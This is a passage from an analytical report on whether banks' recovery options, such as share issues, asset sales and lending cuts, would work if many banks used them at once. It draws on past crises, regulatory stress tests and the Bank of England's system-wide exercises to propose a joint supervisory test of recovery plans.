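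Asset sales were going badly too. In July 2008, the investment bank Merrill Lynch sold mortgage-linked securities with a face value of $30.6bn for $6.7bn, or 22 cents on the dollar. It lent the buyer three-quarters of the price, so it initially received less than $2bn in cash. Some banks later included this kind of seller financing in their recovery plans. Merrill Lynch raised $8.5bn from a share issue at the same time, and seven weeks later it agreed to sell itself to Bank of America. Lehman Brothers raised $6bn in June, then spent the summer trying to sell a stake to a Korean state bank and to find a buyer for its asset management business. It had completed neither deal when it filed for bankruptcy on 15 September.

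Governments then took over as the main source of new capital. In October 2008, Britain committed £37bn to Royal Bank of Scotland, HBOS and Lloyds TSB, and the US Treasury put $125bn into nine large banks. Weder di Mauro (2024), in *Still Too Big To Fail*, puts the total committed to banks at around 25% of GDP each in the United States, Britain and the euro area, and at 130% in Ireland. (These totals include guarantees, so governments did not spend all of it.)

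Even then, a bank with the right contacts could still raise private capital, though it was extremely expensive. Barclays avoided taking capital from the British government by arranging to raise up to £7.3bn, mostly from investors in Qatar and Abu Dhabi, and agreed to pay 14% a year on part of the money. The government money also makes the private market hard to judge, because investors who expected the state to step in had good reason to wait and see the terms.

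### Ten American banks raise capital together, 2009

The American stress test of 2009 is the strongest evidence that banks can succeed in raising capital at the same time. The US government announced the test in February, when confidence in banks was still falling despite the capital injections of the previous autumn. *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2010), a review by Congress's auditors, the GAO, describes how the test worked.

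Regulators estimated what would happen to the 19 largest bank groups, which held about two-thirds of the banking system's assets, if the recession got much worse. Each needed enough capital to end 2010 with tier 1 common capital (similar to today's CET1) of at least 4% of risk-weighted assets. On 7 May, the regulators published each bank's results. Ten groups were short by a total of $74.6bn. They had a month to submit a plan and until 9 November to raise the money. If they couldn't raise it privately, the Treasury would provide it.

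| Bank | Needed | Raised by 9 November | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | $33.9bn | $35.9bn | New shares, sales, conversion |
| Wells Fargo | $13.7bn | $13.7bn | New shares, other |
| GMAC | $11.5bn | $4.6bn | New shares |
| Citigroup | $5.5bn | $5.6bn | Conversion |
| Regions | $2.5bn | $2.5bn | New shares, sales, conversion, other |
| SunTrust | $2.2bn | $2.2bn | New shares, sales, conversion, other |
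| KeyCorp | $1.8bn | $2.3bn | New shares, sales, conversion |
| Morgan Stanley | $1.8bn | $7.0bn | New shares, sales, conversion |
| Fifth Third | $1.1bn | $1.7bn | New shares, sales, conversion |
| PNC | $0.6bn | $1.1bn | New shares, sales |

"Sales" are disposals of businesses or asset portfolios. "Conversion" means exchanging preferred shares for ordinary shares. Preferred shares pay a fixed dividend and rank ahead of ordinary shares. "Other" includes selling shares to employee schemes.

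The day after the results came out, Wells Fargo raised $8.6bn and Morgan Stanley raised $8bn, partly as debt. By the end of September, every bank had met its target except GMAC, a car lender whose requirement included an allowance for the bankruptcies of General Motors and Chrysler. GMAC eventually got $3.8bn from a Treasury programme for the car industry. The Treasury closed its backstop for the stress test in November without investing anything through it.

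According to the Federal Reserve (2009), new issues, mostly of ordinary shares, contributed $39bn, just over half of the requirement. Conversions contributed $23bn. They improve the quality of a bank's capital without bringing in cash, and because they need only existing investors to agree, they are much less exposed to crowding than share issues. Sales of businesses and portfolios contributed $9bn, only about an eighth of the requirement, even though seven of the ten banks used them.

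The banks reached their targets mainly by increasing their capital rather than by shrinking. Across all 19 groups, tier 1 common capital grew by 51% during 2009, while risk-weighted assets fell by 4.3%. The ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets rose from 5.3% to 8.3%, and would have reached about 8.0% if those assets had stayed the same. Some of the added capital was public money already in Citigroup, where the Treasury swapped $25bn of its preferred shares for ordinary ones.

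#### Why did it work?

The results probably made it easier for investors to tell the banks apart. Regulators had assumed that banks would lose 9.1% of their loans over two years, a higher rate than American commercial banks had suffered in any two-year period since 1921, including the Great Depression. Investors had a much clearer picture than in February of a bank that had passed or knew exactly how much capital it lacked. The regulators' order to raise capital also reduced adverse selection.

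The backstop could have mattered a great deal even though no bank used it. Someone buying Wells Fargo shares knew that the bank would get its full amount whatever other investors did, and that the Treasury would also support the other large banks. GAO reports that some observers believe publishing such results without a backstop could cause runs on the weaker banks. However, the Treasury announced the backstop in February and private investors didn't return in large numbers until the spring, so the promise of public money was probably not enough by itself.

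The banks were also lucky in their timing. American share prices had risen by about a third between their low in March and the day of the results, and the economy then did better than in the regulators' adverse scenario, except on unemployment. The ten banks' new issues, $39bn over six months, were also small next to a stock market worth roughly $10 trillion, so they may not have been enough to crowd it.

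So ten banks can raise capital at the same time, at least in a large, recovering market when the state is supporting them. This does not show that the same banks could have done it in October 2008.

### Europe's capital exercise, 2011–12

Europe tried something similar two years later, in worse conditions. Investors were worried about the government bonds of countries such as Greece and Italy, which European banks owned in large amounts. In October 2011, the EBA announced that a group of large banks would need a core tier 1 ratio of 9% by the end of June 2012, up from 5%, after setting aside an extra buffer against their government bonds. (Core tier 1 was the European forerunner of CET1.)

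The EBA's *Final report on the implementation of Capital Plans* (2012) describes the plans as a success. The 27 banks it covers had a combined capital shortfall of €76bn and strengthened their capital positions by €115.7bn.

| Measure | Effect, in capital raised or released |
|---|---|
| New shares, retained profits and some conversions | €43.6bn |
| Further conversions due in October 2012 | €6.4bn |
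| New convertible securities | €7.6bn |
| Other changes to capital, such as smaller deductions | €25.5bn |
| Asset disposals | €6.9bn |
| Other cuts in risk-weighted assets | €25.6bn |

Measures that added capital directly made up 72% of the total. The EBA stressed that cuts in lending had reduced risk-weighted assets by just 0.87%. Asset sales removed a further €77bn of risk-weighted assets, or 1.6%. A few banks made most of these sales, mainly of assets outside their core business, especially dollar assets held outside the EU.

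The group of 27 banks excludes some of the worst cases. The EBA had originally found a combined shortfall of €115bn at 37 banks. It left six Greek banks, which were short by €30bn, to Greece's international rescue programme. Dexia, Volksbank and WestLB were already in deep restructuring, and Bankia joined them in May 2012. These ten banks accounted for about a third of the original shortfall. Three of the remaining 27 relied on government backstops that were still under way at the end of June, and €4.3bn of the €115.7bn comes from those backstops.

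#### Did the banks raise equity or cut lending?

The EBA's figures show what the banks did, but not what they would have done anyway. To find out, Gropp, Mosk and colleagues (2019), in *Banks Response to Higher Capital Requirements*, took advantage of the way the EBA had chosen the banks. It started with the largest bank in each country and worked down until it had covered half of that country's banking sector. A medium-sized bank could therefore be in the exercise if it came from a small country and outside it if it came from a large one. This gave the researchers pairs of similar banks, only one of which faced the new requirement, and they compared how each changed:

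Effect of the exercise = change at banks in the exercise − change at similar banks outside it

*Bank Response to Higher Capital Requirements* (Mosk, 2018) reports that the banks in the exercise raised their core tier 1 ratios by 1.9 percentage points more than the comparison banks. Both groups increased their core tier 1 capital by 19%, so the effect of the exercise on capital was about zero. The higher ratios came from lower risk-weighted assets.

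The banks mostly cut their exposure to companies and households. A fall in lending might mean that customers wanted to borrow less, so the researchers looked at companies that borrowed from several banks. In syndicated loans, which a group of banks makes jointly, banks in the exercise cut credit by 17 percentage points relative to the comparison banks. Other lenders didn't fully make up the difference. Asset growth was 4 percentage points lower, investment growth 6 points lower and sales growth 5 points lower at companies that had depended heavily on banks in the exercise than at companies that had depended on them less. This result came from unlisted companies, probably because they had fewer other places to borrow.

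Banks with more subordinated debt, which ranks behind other debt for repayment, were more likely to shrink and to retire some of that debt, as Admati and colleagues' debt overhang argument predicts.

*Supranational Rules, National Discretion* (Gropp, Mosk and colleagues, 2023) casts doubt on some of the capital as well. The average bank in the exercise raised its capital ratio by 2.02 percentage points between 2010 and 2012. Smaller deductions contributed 0.80 points, lower risk-weighted assets 0.61 and higher book equity 0.60. Deductions are items, such as goodwill and some tax assets, that banks subtract from book equity when they calculate regulatory capital. National authorities helped banks reduce them, for example by turning tax assets that had to be deducted into tax credits with a government guarantee. This was a form of public support, though not one usually called a bailout. The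 researchers also found no sign that investors in credit default swaps, which insure against a bank's default, saw the banks in the exercise as safer than the others.

Most of this can be reconciled with the EBA's account. The EBA counted everything that 27 banks with a shortfall did, including what they would have done anyway, while the researchers measured the exercise's effect across a wider group of banks. The researchers' approach is more useful for judging recovery options because it shows what banks choose when a supervisor suddenly requires a higher ratio.

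This comparison can't show how much crowding there was, however. If 61 banks competing for capital made it more expensive for every bank in Europe, the comparison banks paid more too, and subtracting one group's change from the other's removes the effect. A share issue by the Italian bank UniCredit in January 2012 suggests that conditions were bad. UniCredit raised €7.5bn, but it had to offer a discount of 43% to the theoretical ex-rights price, and its shares lost more than a third of their value within a week of it announcing the terms.

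#### Why were the results so different from 2009?

Mosk blames the choice of target. The American regulators told each bank how many dollars to raise, while the EBA set a ratio. The example bank, with €3bn of CET1 and €50bn of risk-weighted assets, could raise its ratio from 6% to 8% by issuing €1bn of shares or shedding €12.5bn of risk-weighted assets. If its supervisor instead tells it to raise €1bn, shedding assets won't meet the target.

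This is plausible, but the target wasn't the only difference. The American economy was recovering by the time the banks issued shares, while the euro area was sliding back into recession. The US Treasury could afford to support every bank, whereas some European governments were themselves struggling to borrow. The ECB did provide strong liquidity support, lending banks around €1 trillion for three years in two operations in December 2011 and February 2012, which reduced the pressure on them to sell assets quickly.

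### March 2020

The pandemic is the only system-wide shock since 2008 that hit every large economy at once. Few banks got as far as using their recovery options, so it did not test them as severely as it could have.

Several markets closed or nearly closed in March 2020. Investors wanted cash so badly that they sold even US government bonds, normally the easiest assets to sell. New bond issues in Europe almost stopped for a time, and companies drew on their credit lines, which used up banks' cash. Shares in euro-area banks fell by over 40% in about a month. A bank that needed to sell shares or a subsidiary in those weeks would have struggled, much as the ECB's 60% calculation assumes.

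Central banks responded within days. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates to near zero and bought over $1 trillion of government bonds within weeks. The ECB announced €750bn of purchases, and in June it lent banks €1.3 trillion on very cheap terms. Supervisors let banks use their capital and liquidity buffers. Governments paid wages and guaranteed business loans, and many borrowers could postpone their payments. As a result, the wave of defaults that banks had started to prepare for did not happen.

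Banks also had far more capital than in 2007. Weder di Mauro writes that regulators generally took the banks' resilience as proof that the post-2008 reforms had worked. The extra capital surely helped, but governments absorbed so much of the shock that it is hard to say how much the reforms contributed. It is even harder to draw conclusions about share issues or disposals, because hardly any bank had to attempt them.

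Banks did use some milder options at the same time, and these worked. The eight largest American banks suspended their share buybacks together on 15 March. A day later they announced they were all borrowing from the discount window, the Federal Reserve's standing facility for loans to banks. Banks usually avoid it because borrowing there looks weak, so they went together to remove that stigma. In Europe, the ECB asked banks to stop paying dividends, which kept nearly €30bn of capital in the system. None of these steps required a buyer, so one bank's action didn't make another's less effective. Acting together may even have helped, because a bank that cuts its dividend along with everyone else reveals nothing about its own health.

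Authorities also relaxed capital buffers in 2020, but they decided to do so only after the crisis had begun. The banking industry wanted recovery plans to assume this relief in advance.

### The bank failures of 2023

In March 2023, three American banks collapsed within five days, and the Swiss authorities arranged a rescue of Credit Suisse. A fourth American bank, First Republic, failed on 1 May. These cases come closest to the combined scenario in a recovery plan.

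The common shock was the rise in interest rates. Angeloni, Claessens and colleagues, in *Much Money, Little Capital, and Few Reforms*, explain that years of low rates and central bank bond purchases had filled banks with short-term deposits, which they used to buy long-term assets. When rates rose, those assets lost value and depositors began to move their money, which threatened the solvency of the riskiest banks. At the end of 2022, American banks had about $620bn of unrealized losses on securities. The great majority of these banks survived, so the shared losses can't fully explain why a few failed.

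#### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse used two classic recovery options, raising capital and selling assets, and both went roughly as planned. In late 2022, it raised CHF 4bn through a sale of shares to selected investors, led by Saudi National Bank, and a rights issue in which shareholders took up 98% of the shares. It also agreed to sell a large part of its securitised products business to the American investment firm Apollo, and completed the first stage in February 2023. The bank intended this and other sales to shrink the business from $75bn of assets to about $20bn.

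The bank still failed, and Weder di Mauro argues that a lack of capital was not the reason, at least for the group as a whole. Its CET1 ratio was above 14% going into the crisis. Its problems were years of losses, scandals and poor risk management, including a $5.5bn loss in 2021 when the investment firm Archegos collapsed. From 2021, its share price fell by over 90% while an index of European bank shares rose by about 10%, which is strong evidence that its problems were mainly specific to the bank.

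In October 2022, a false social media post led wealthy clients in Asia to withdraw money from Credit Suisse. The outflows slowed by the end of the year, but the American bank failures set off another run in March 2023. On 15 March, the chairman of Saudi National Bank ruled out investing more in Credit Suisse, and its shares plunged. The Swiss central bank offered emergency loans, which gave the bank a few more days. UBS then agreed to buy it for CHF 3bn, with a state guarantee against up to CHF 9bn of losses and much larger liquidity support.

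Crowding had little to do with what happened at Credit Suisse. Few other large European banks were trying to raise capital or sell businesses in late 2022, which may be one reason Credit Suisse could. Its experience shows a weakness in measuring recovery capacity by capital ratios, because the options restored its ratio when clients were no longer judging the bank by it.

#### Silicon Valley Bank

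Silicon Valley Bank lent to technology start-ups and took their deposits. On 8 March 2023, it announced that it had sold $21bn of securities, mostly government bonds, at an after-tax loss of $1.8bn, and would raise $2.25bn by issuing shares. The private equity firm General Atlantic had agreed to provide $0.5bn of this if the bank raised the rest.

The bank found enough buyers for its bonds and got its cash, but it took a loss because higher interest rates had pushed down the price. The loss would have been about the same if no other bank had sold bonds, so it was a common-cause loss.

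However, the sale made the share issue essential. As section 3 explained, a bank can't improve its capital ratio by selling government bonds at a loss. Silicon Valley Bank's capital ratio also didn't reflect losses on its bonds until it sold them, so the sale made the loss visible. Depositors could then work out that more losses might follow, because the bank carried another $91bn of securities at cost, with unrealised losses of about $15bn against equity of about $16bn.

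On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew $42bn from Silicon Valley Bank, about a quarter of its deposits. Its share issue collapsed, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. The run's speed was largely the bank's own doing, because about 94% of its deposits were uninsured and many of its customers knew each other or shared investors.

Zhang (2026), in *Too Scared to Use*, describes how the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) then used emergency powers to protect uninsured depositors at the failed banks, while the Federal Reserve supported the rest of the banking system with a new lending programme. The programme lent against government bonds at their face value, so other banks no longer had to sell bonds at a loss to raise cash. Bond sales therefore became largely unnecessary as a recovery option before anyone could see how well they would have worked for many banks at once.

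Silicon Valley Bank had filed a "living will" in 2022, and regulators set it aside. Zhang argues that such plans deal with one firm's distress and can't reassure a whole system in a panic. That is a reasonable worry about recovery plans too, but the 2023 failures are weak evidence for it, because a living will covers how to wind up a bank after it fails, not how to save it. The OCC's guidelines on recovery planning also didn't apply to Silicon Valley Bank or First Republic, since neither was a national bank.

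#### First Republic

First Republic had a similar weakness, with many uninsured deposits and a large portfolio of low fixed-rate mortgages to wealthy customers. When depositors started to leave, it borrowed heavily from the Federal Reserve and the Federal Home Loan Banks, a government-sponsored network that lends to banks. On 16 March, eleven large banks deposited $30bn with First Republic to show their confidence in it. They had the money partly because customers fleeing smaller banks had been moving deposits to them. A bank could hardly have included such help from rivals in its recovery plan.

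None of this added any capital, and First Republic spent the next six weeks looking for investors or buyers for its assets. The bank carried about $137bn of mortgages at cost, but at market prices they were worth around $19bn less, which was more than its entire equity of $17bn. This made a sale difficult, because any buyer would have had to record the mortgages at the lower value and make up the difference. In late April, the bank revealed that it had lost over $100bn of deposits in the first quarter, before counting the $30bn from other banks. Regulators closed it on 1 May and sold it to JPMorgan Chase, but only after the FDIC had agreed to share losses on the loans. The FDIC at first estimated the cost to its insurance fund at $13bn.

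PacWest, a Californian lender that also lost many deposits, got through the crisis. In May 2023 it sold $2.6bn of construction loans for about $2.4bn, a discount of nearly 8%. With a CET1 ratio of about 9% and a typical risk weight of 100%, its break-even discount was about 9%, so the sale brought in cash but barely changed its capital ratio. PacWest also borrowed from the Federal Reserve's emergency programme throughout the spring. Later that year it merged with Banc of California, and two private equity firms put in $400m.

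## Can the plans of many firms be tested together?

Past crises can't show how well banks' recovery options would have worked without public support, but supervisors can learn more by giving many firms the same imaginary crisis, asking each what it would do, and checking whether the answers are compatible. The Bank of England has completed one such exercise and was partway through a second in November 2026. Neither tested banks' recovery plans, but a supervisor could adapt the method to do so.

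### How a joint test works

In an ordinary stress test, the authority fixes variables such as interest rates and share prices in advance, and each bank calculates its losses. The banks' planned responses don't change those variables. If ten banks each plan to sell €10bn of loans, all ten can use the price in the scenario, even though together they would be offering €100bn of loans to the same buyers.

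In a joint test, the authority asks firms what they would buy, sell, borrow and lend, and then adds up the answers. This shows whether planned sales exceed planned purchases, or whether some firms expect to borrow money that others don't intend to lend. The authority then changes the scenario to reflect the results, for example by lowering the price of loans, and asks the firms whether they would still do the same.

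The fire-sale models in section 3 also add up sales across banks, but they have to assume how banks behave. In the final report on its first exercise, the Bank of England (2024) argues that such models are poor at capturing complex behaviour in a stress, and that this has limited their influence on policy. Asking the firms avoids this problem, but the results then depend on the quality of the firms' answers.

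### The first exercise: two weeks of market panic

The Bank of England launched its first "system-wide exploratory scenario" in June 2023. Around 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and central counterparties (which stand between the two sides of a trade and guarantee it). Together they accounted for over 60% of trading in British government bonds (gilts) in 2023.

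The scenario was a sudden geopolitical crisis lasting ten business days. Gilt yields rose by 1.15 percentage points, slightly less than in the British gilt crisis of 2022. The extra yield investors demand on good-quality sterling corporate bonds rose by 1.3 percentage points, about as much as in the market panic of 2020. A medium-sized hedge fund also defaulted. The exercise focused on gilts, sterling corporate bonds, related derivatives and gilt repo (short-term loans secured on gilts).

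In the first round, firms other than banks modelled their losses day by day and explained how they would respond. Banks reported how much they would lend to these firms and how many bonds they would buy from them. The Bank of England scaled the answers up to estimate the effect on whole markets, and looked for cases where firms had misjudged what others would do. For the second round, it made the scenario worse to reflect these answers. Corporate bond prices fell further, and repo and the derivatives that firms use to hedge became harder to get. Firms could then change their answers.

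The non-bank firms needed about £101bn. Of this, £94bn was for margin calls, which are demands for more collateral when a trade loses value or becomes riskier, and the rest was for investors withdrawing money from funds. The firms met £80bn by pledging securities they already owned, so they didn't have to sell them straight away. They also took £9bn out of money market funds, borrowed £6bn through repo and used £3bn of cash.

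#### Where the firms' expectations clashed

Many non-bank firms expected to borrow more through repo than banks were prepared to lend. The banks had the capacity to lend and were willing to borrow from the central bank. But they said they would tighten their terms and generally refuse extra loans at the start of the shock, and some might not renew existing loans. The amounts can be large. Since 2020, hedge funds as a group have gone from lending a net £45bn in the gilt repo market to borrowing almost £60bn, mostly for two weeks or less.

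This looks more like a common-cause loss than crowding, because the banks held back mainly to reduce their own risk and out of worry that borrowers might default. A supervisor looking only at the banks' balance sheets would have concluded that the money was available.

Sterling corporate bonds were a much clearer case of crowding. Many pension schemes invest in gilts through funds that use borrowed money. When gilts fell in the scenario, these funds asked the schemes for more cash, and the schemes sold corporate bonds to provide it. Other firms were selling the same bonds to raise cash or reduce risk. Banks were willing to hold only a limited amount, and investors looking for bargains were too slow to buy. The Bank of England concluded that the market could suffer a "jump to illiquidity", in which prices have to fall rapidly before anyone will buy. A pension scheme could reasonably have planned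 to sell some corporate bonds in a crisis, but it could not have known how many others planned to do the same.

The gilt market coped better. Sales and purchases roughly balanced, partly because the pension funds' managers had built up larger reserves of collateral after 2022. But the Bank of England warned that further sales would quickly have used up banks' willingness to buy.

For recovery planning, the repo result is probably the most useful. A troubled bank that expects to borrow from other banks would be approaching some of the same cautious lenders. But the exercise is of little use for judging share issues or disposals, which take months. It also left out large losses on bank loans, because banks wouldn't know the full losses within two weeks, so no bank came under enough stress to need its recovery plan.

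### The second exercise: private markets

The second exercise, launched in December 2025, covers private equity funds, which buy whole companies, and private credit funds, which lend to companies directly. These funds matter to banks' recovery plans because they are potential buyers, as Apollo was at Credit Suisse. If the funds need cash in a recession, banks can't rely on them to replace other banks as buyers.

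The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) sets out a five-year recession. A shortage of technology parts and a jump in energy prices cause high inflation and falling output.

| Measure | Change in the scenario |
|---|---|
| British share prices | Fall by 35% |
| UK output | Falls by 4% |
| UK inflation | Peaks at 7% |
| Bank of England interest rate | Rises to 7% |
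| UK unemployment | Peaks at 7.5% |
| Extra interest on risky European company loans | Rises by 3.9 percentage points |
| UK growth in years 3 to 5 | 0.7% a year |

This is much closer than a two-week panic to the kind of crisis in a bank's recovery plan. It allows time for loans to go bad and for a bank to sell a business, and the slow recovery means a firm can't just wait a few months for prices to rise again.

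Forty-six firms, including banks, insurers and pension funds, are taking part in the Bank of England's test of private markets. *Bank of England tests resilience of private markets to severe global shock* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, says 17 are alternative asset managers, which run private equity and private credit funds. After the first round, the Bank gives participants combined information on how the others acted, and they can revise their answers.

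The exercise looks at several ways these firms might act alike. Private equity funds may struggle to sell the companies they own, which would leave them with less cash for new purchases. Investors may also want their money back, as had already begun to happen at some American private credit funds by March 2026. City AM's *Bank of England rebuffs calls to speed up ‘shadow banking’ stress test* (2026) reports that BlackRock, Blackstone and Blue Owl were among the managers that restricted withdrawals after a wave of requests. A fund facing such requests is unlikely to be keen to buy a bank's loans.

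No results were available by 18 November 2026. *Bank of England studia il contagio del credito privato* (tradingcenter.it, 2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, said the Bank of England was close to publishing interim findings. The final report is due in 2027.

### What the UK regulator does with recovery plans

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, already has a simple way of looking at recovery plans together. As Sellar and Adeleye describe, it compares the capital that banks plan to issue with what they raised in the financial crisis.

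The comparison could catch a serious problem with little work. In 2008, four banks sought about £21bn. If the plans of similar banks now called for a total of £40bn over a few months, the PRA would have good reason to doubt them, even if each plan looked sensible by itself.

It is only a rough guide, however, because investors may have more money now than in 2008, or be less willing to put it into banks. Underwriters may also be less willing to buy unsold shares.

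### How a supervisor could test recovery plans jointly

A fuller test could have five steps. Supervisors already do parts of most of these steps, but the complete procedure is a proposal. Two respondents to the EBA's 2013 consultation asked for something similar.

| Step | Documented practice | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect the options | Supervisors receive banks' plans, and the ECB has analysed 93 together | Have every bank value its options in the same scenario |
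| 2. Group them | The ECB and EBA have compared options by type | Group them by asset, likely buyer and timing |
| 3. Compare the totals with market capacity | The PRA can do this for new capital, using the financial crisis as a guide | Do it for loans and businesses too, and ask buyers what they could afford |
| 4. Cut the values | EU supervisors can reduce a bank's estimate if its assumptions are unrealistic | Reduce it because of other banks' plans |
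| 5. Tell the banks and repeat | The Bank of England did this for financial markets | Do it for recovery options |

A common scenario is important in the first step because each bank designs its scenarios around its own weaknesses. One bank may value a loan sale in a mild recession and another in a housing crash. Adding those two figures would be of little use in assessing either crisis. EU supervisors already have to consider what happens if several banks use their recovery plans at the same time, and a shared scenario would give them a more consistent basis for doing so.

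In the second step, the supervisor would need to check which options would compete for the same buyers at the same time, because their names may not show this. One bank's sale of mortgages and another's sale of a mortgage lender may attract the same buyers. But two sales of the same type of loan may hardly compete if one takes place in the second month of a crisis and the other in the fifteenth.

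The third step is the hardest because past crises give only a rough idea of how much investors can provide. The supervisor could also ask insurers, pension funds and private equity firms what they would buy and at what price. The Bank of England's exercises benefit from including both buyers and sellers, since almost all the firms in a test limited to banks in recovery would be sellers.

#### A worked example

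Suppose a supervisor tests ten copies of the example bank, each with a CET1 ratio of 6%. For simplicity, the table gives each option's benefit as the amount of new CET1 that would have the same effect on the ratio. Each €1bn raises a bank's ratio by 2 percentage points.

Each of the ten banks plans to gain €1bn from issuing shares, €0.5bn from selling a business and €0.3bn from cutting dividends and costs. The supervisor estimates that investors would buy only €5bn of the planned €10bn of shares, and that limited demand for the businesses would reduce the total gain from sales from €5bn to €3bn. It divides these amounts equally among the banks.

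| | Bank's own plan | After first round | After second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share issue | €1.0bn | €0.5bn | €0.5bn |
| Sale of a business | €0.5bn | €0.3bn | €0.3bn |
| Dividend and cost cuts | €0.3bn | €0.3bn | €0.3bn |
| Loan sale | None | None | €0.2bn |
| Total benefit | €1.8bn | €1.1bn | €1.3bn |
| CET1 ratio after recovery | 9.6% | 8.2% | 8.6% |

After the first round, the supervisor tells the banks that their plans would bring their ratios to 8.2%, not 9.6%. Each bank responds by adding a loan sale, expecting a benefit of €0.4bn that would raise its ratio to 9%. But all ten banks have added such a sale, and the supervisor finds that the market could provide only half the expected benefit, so each ratio reaches 8.6%.

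The supervisor had to go beyond the first round to find an option that was still worth something, and it had to add up the plans again after the banks revised them to see the crowding in the loan market. Further rounds might be needed if the banks then found another option, but each would probably matter less as the banks ran out of things to sell.

The example assumes that investors treat all the banks alike. In a real crisis, they would probably favour the strongest, and the weakest might raise nothing. The supervisor would also have to avoid counting the same investors' money towards both share issues and business sales.

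### Would banks reveal too much?

Recovery plans contain sensitive information, such as which subsidiaries a bank would sell if it got into trouble. But supervisors already have the plans, and a joint test doesn't require them to show one bank's plan to another. The Bank of England will publish only combined results from its private markets exercise, according to AIMA, a trade body for alternative investment managers. City AM notes that the Bank can't force private credit firms to take part, but Carlyle and Oaktree, among others, signed up. They presumably thought the safeguards were good enough.

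Combined results conceal each bank's plans less well when the group is small. If ten banks plan to issue €10bn of shares in total, a bank that plans to issue €1bn learns only that the other nine plan to issue €1bn each on average. If only two banks plan to sell a credit card business and the supervisor gives them the total, each can subtract its own figure to work out the other's exact figure. The supervisor could avoid this by giving a broad range, or by saying only that a particular option looks crowded.

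The information could also change how banks behave in a real crisis. Banks already have a reason to sell before their rivals do, and learning how many others plan to sell the same loans might strengthen that reason and start the fire sale earlier. But a bank that finds out years in advance has time to prepare another option, which is much harder once a crisis has begun.

### Would firms do what they say?

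A firm that has never faced a particular crisis can't be sure how it would react, and it may want to look calm and well prepared to its supervisor. The Bank of England accepts that its results reflect the actions firms reported and aren't a forecast. It compared the answers with its own models, spoke to around 20 firms outside the exercise, and questioned participants about actions that differed from what they had done in earlier crises.

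Another useful check is to ask both sides of a transaction. If a hedge fund says its bank will lend to it and the bank says it won't, one of them must be wrong. The bank's answer seems more believable here, since it makes the bank look less helpful in a crisis. This check works only if the supervisor asks the right buyers and lenders, which may be difficult when they are foreign firms it doesn't supervise.

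A joint test of recovery plans could also give banks a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the supervisor divides the €5bn available for shares in proportion to what each bank plans to issue. If nine banks report €1bn each and the tenth reports €2bn, the total is €11bn, so the tenth is credited with €0.91bn and each of the others with €0.45bn. The supervisor would therefore need to check each bank's figures separately before comparing them, as it should already do when it reviews the plans.

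### How much depends on the scenario?

The first exercise might have produced quite different results a year later. It used firms' positions on 31 October 2023, when hedge funds were net lenders in the gilt repo market. During 2024 they became large net borrowers, so banks' reluctance to lend could have caused more forced sales. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) says that hedge funds' net repo borrowing had declined somewhat since July.

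Repeating the whole exercise often enough to keep up would be expensive. The first exercise took 17 months from launch to final report. A House of Lords committee wanted the second to go faster, but the governor, Andrew Bailey, kept to the original timetable. The Bank of England's *Letter from the Governor to Baroness Noakes* explains that the Bank had to limit the cost and burden on participating firms. Between full tests, the Bank intends to use its own models to update the first exercise's findings.

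This would be easier for recovery plans, because large banks already update them at least once a year. Once the supervisor had the options in a common format, it could change its assumptions about the market without consulting the banks again. In the worked example, if investors bought only €2bn of shares instead of €5bn, each bank would reach 7.6% after the first round instead of 8.2%. If nobody bought any shares or businesses, each bank would reach only 6.6%. This case is essentially the ECB's calculation from section 5. Running the cases in between would show the supervisor how much money investors need to have before the banks' plans start to work.

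## What would make recovery options more reliable in a common shock?

A joint test may reveal that ten banks are counting on the same €5bn from investors, but it can't make more money available. The possible remedies differ mainly in who provides the missing money and when. A bank can save some of it during the crisis, its investors can provide it beforehand, or the state can provide it when nobody else will.

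### Cutting dividends, costs and lending

Many banks can cut their dividends at once without reducing what the others save, as they did in 2020. But the sums are small. In the worked example in section 7, dividend and cost cuts were worth €0.3bn to each bank, enough to raise a CET1 ratio from 6% to 6.6%. The same shock can also make these options fail at many banks at once. Cancelling a dividend saves only what the bank would otherwise have paid, and in a deep recession it may have no profit to pay out. Cost cuts can raise costs at first, because redundancy payments come before the savings.

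Cutting lending can achieve much more. Suppose a fifth of the example bank's loans fall due within a year and the bank renews none of them. Its risk-weighted assets fall from €50bn to €40bn and its ratio rises from 6% to 7.5%, without selling any assets at a discount. If only one bank does this, most of its borrowers can go to a competitor.

If all ten banks cut lending, many borrowers can't find credit elsewhere. Some default, and others cut jobs and orders, which causes more defaults. If the extra defaults cost each bank €0.3bn, its ratio ends up at 6.75% and half the benefit of the cuts is lost. At €0.6bn, all of it is lost. There is evidence of harm to borrowers from Europe's 2011 capital exercise, after which companies that depended on the participating banks grew and invested less. A supervisor should probably be as wary of a plan that relies on lending cuts as of one that relies on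 fire sales, even though a bank can cut lending by itself.

### Preparing options and adding new ones

Preparing a subsidiary for sale mostly saves time. A bank can separate the subsidiary's computer systems and contracts in advance, and keep its accounts ready for buyers to inspect. The bank has to pay for this in good years, even though the sale may never happen. The money is probably well spent if the bank later gets into trouble alone. In a common shock, selling quickly helps partly because the bank reaches buyers before other sellers do, and not every bank can be first. If preparation shortens every bank's sale from twelve months to four, ten businesses for sale could reach the same buyers within four months instead of twelve.

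Adding recovery options helps most when the new ones depend on something the existing ones don't. In the panic example in section 5, each option that relies on the market fails 60% of the time during a panic, so a bank with two of them loses both 36% of the time. Adding a third option of the same kind reduces the chance that all of them fail to about 22%. Instead adding one that fails 20% of the time, whether or not there is a panic, reduces it to about 7%.

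Such options may be hard to find. Karamichailidou and Mayes (2015), in *Bank Resolution and Recovery*, point out that the mergers that rescued banks in the last crisis made the survivors larger and left fewer possible partners for future mergers. Their example is Nordea, a large Nordic bank. A merger with Danske Bank would have created a group with over 40% of the market, and the Norwegian state owned a third of another candidate, DnB NOR. Nordea might still lack a suitable partner however well it prepared for a merger.

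### Capital raised before the crisis

The most direct remedy is for banks to start with more capital. If the example bank had begun with €7bn of CET1 instead of €5bn, the same €2bn loss would have left it with a ratio of 10% instead of 6%, and it wouldn't have needed its recovery options. Ten banks can all use their own buffers at once. Banks with more capital can also absorb larger discounts if they have to sell loans.

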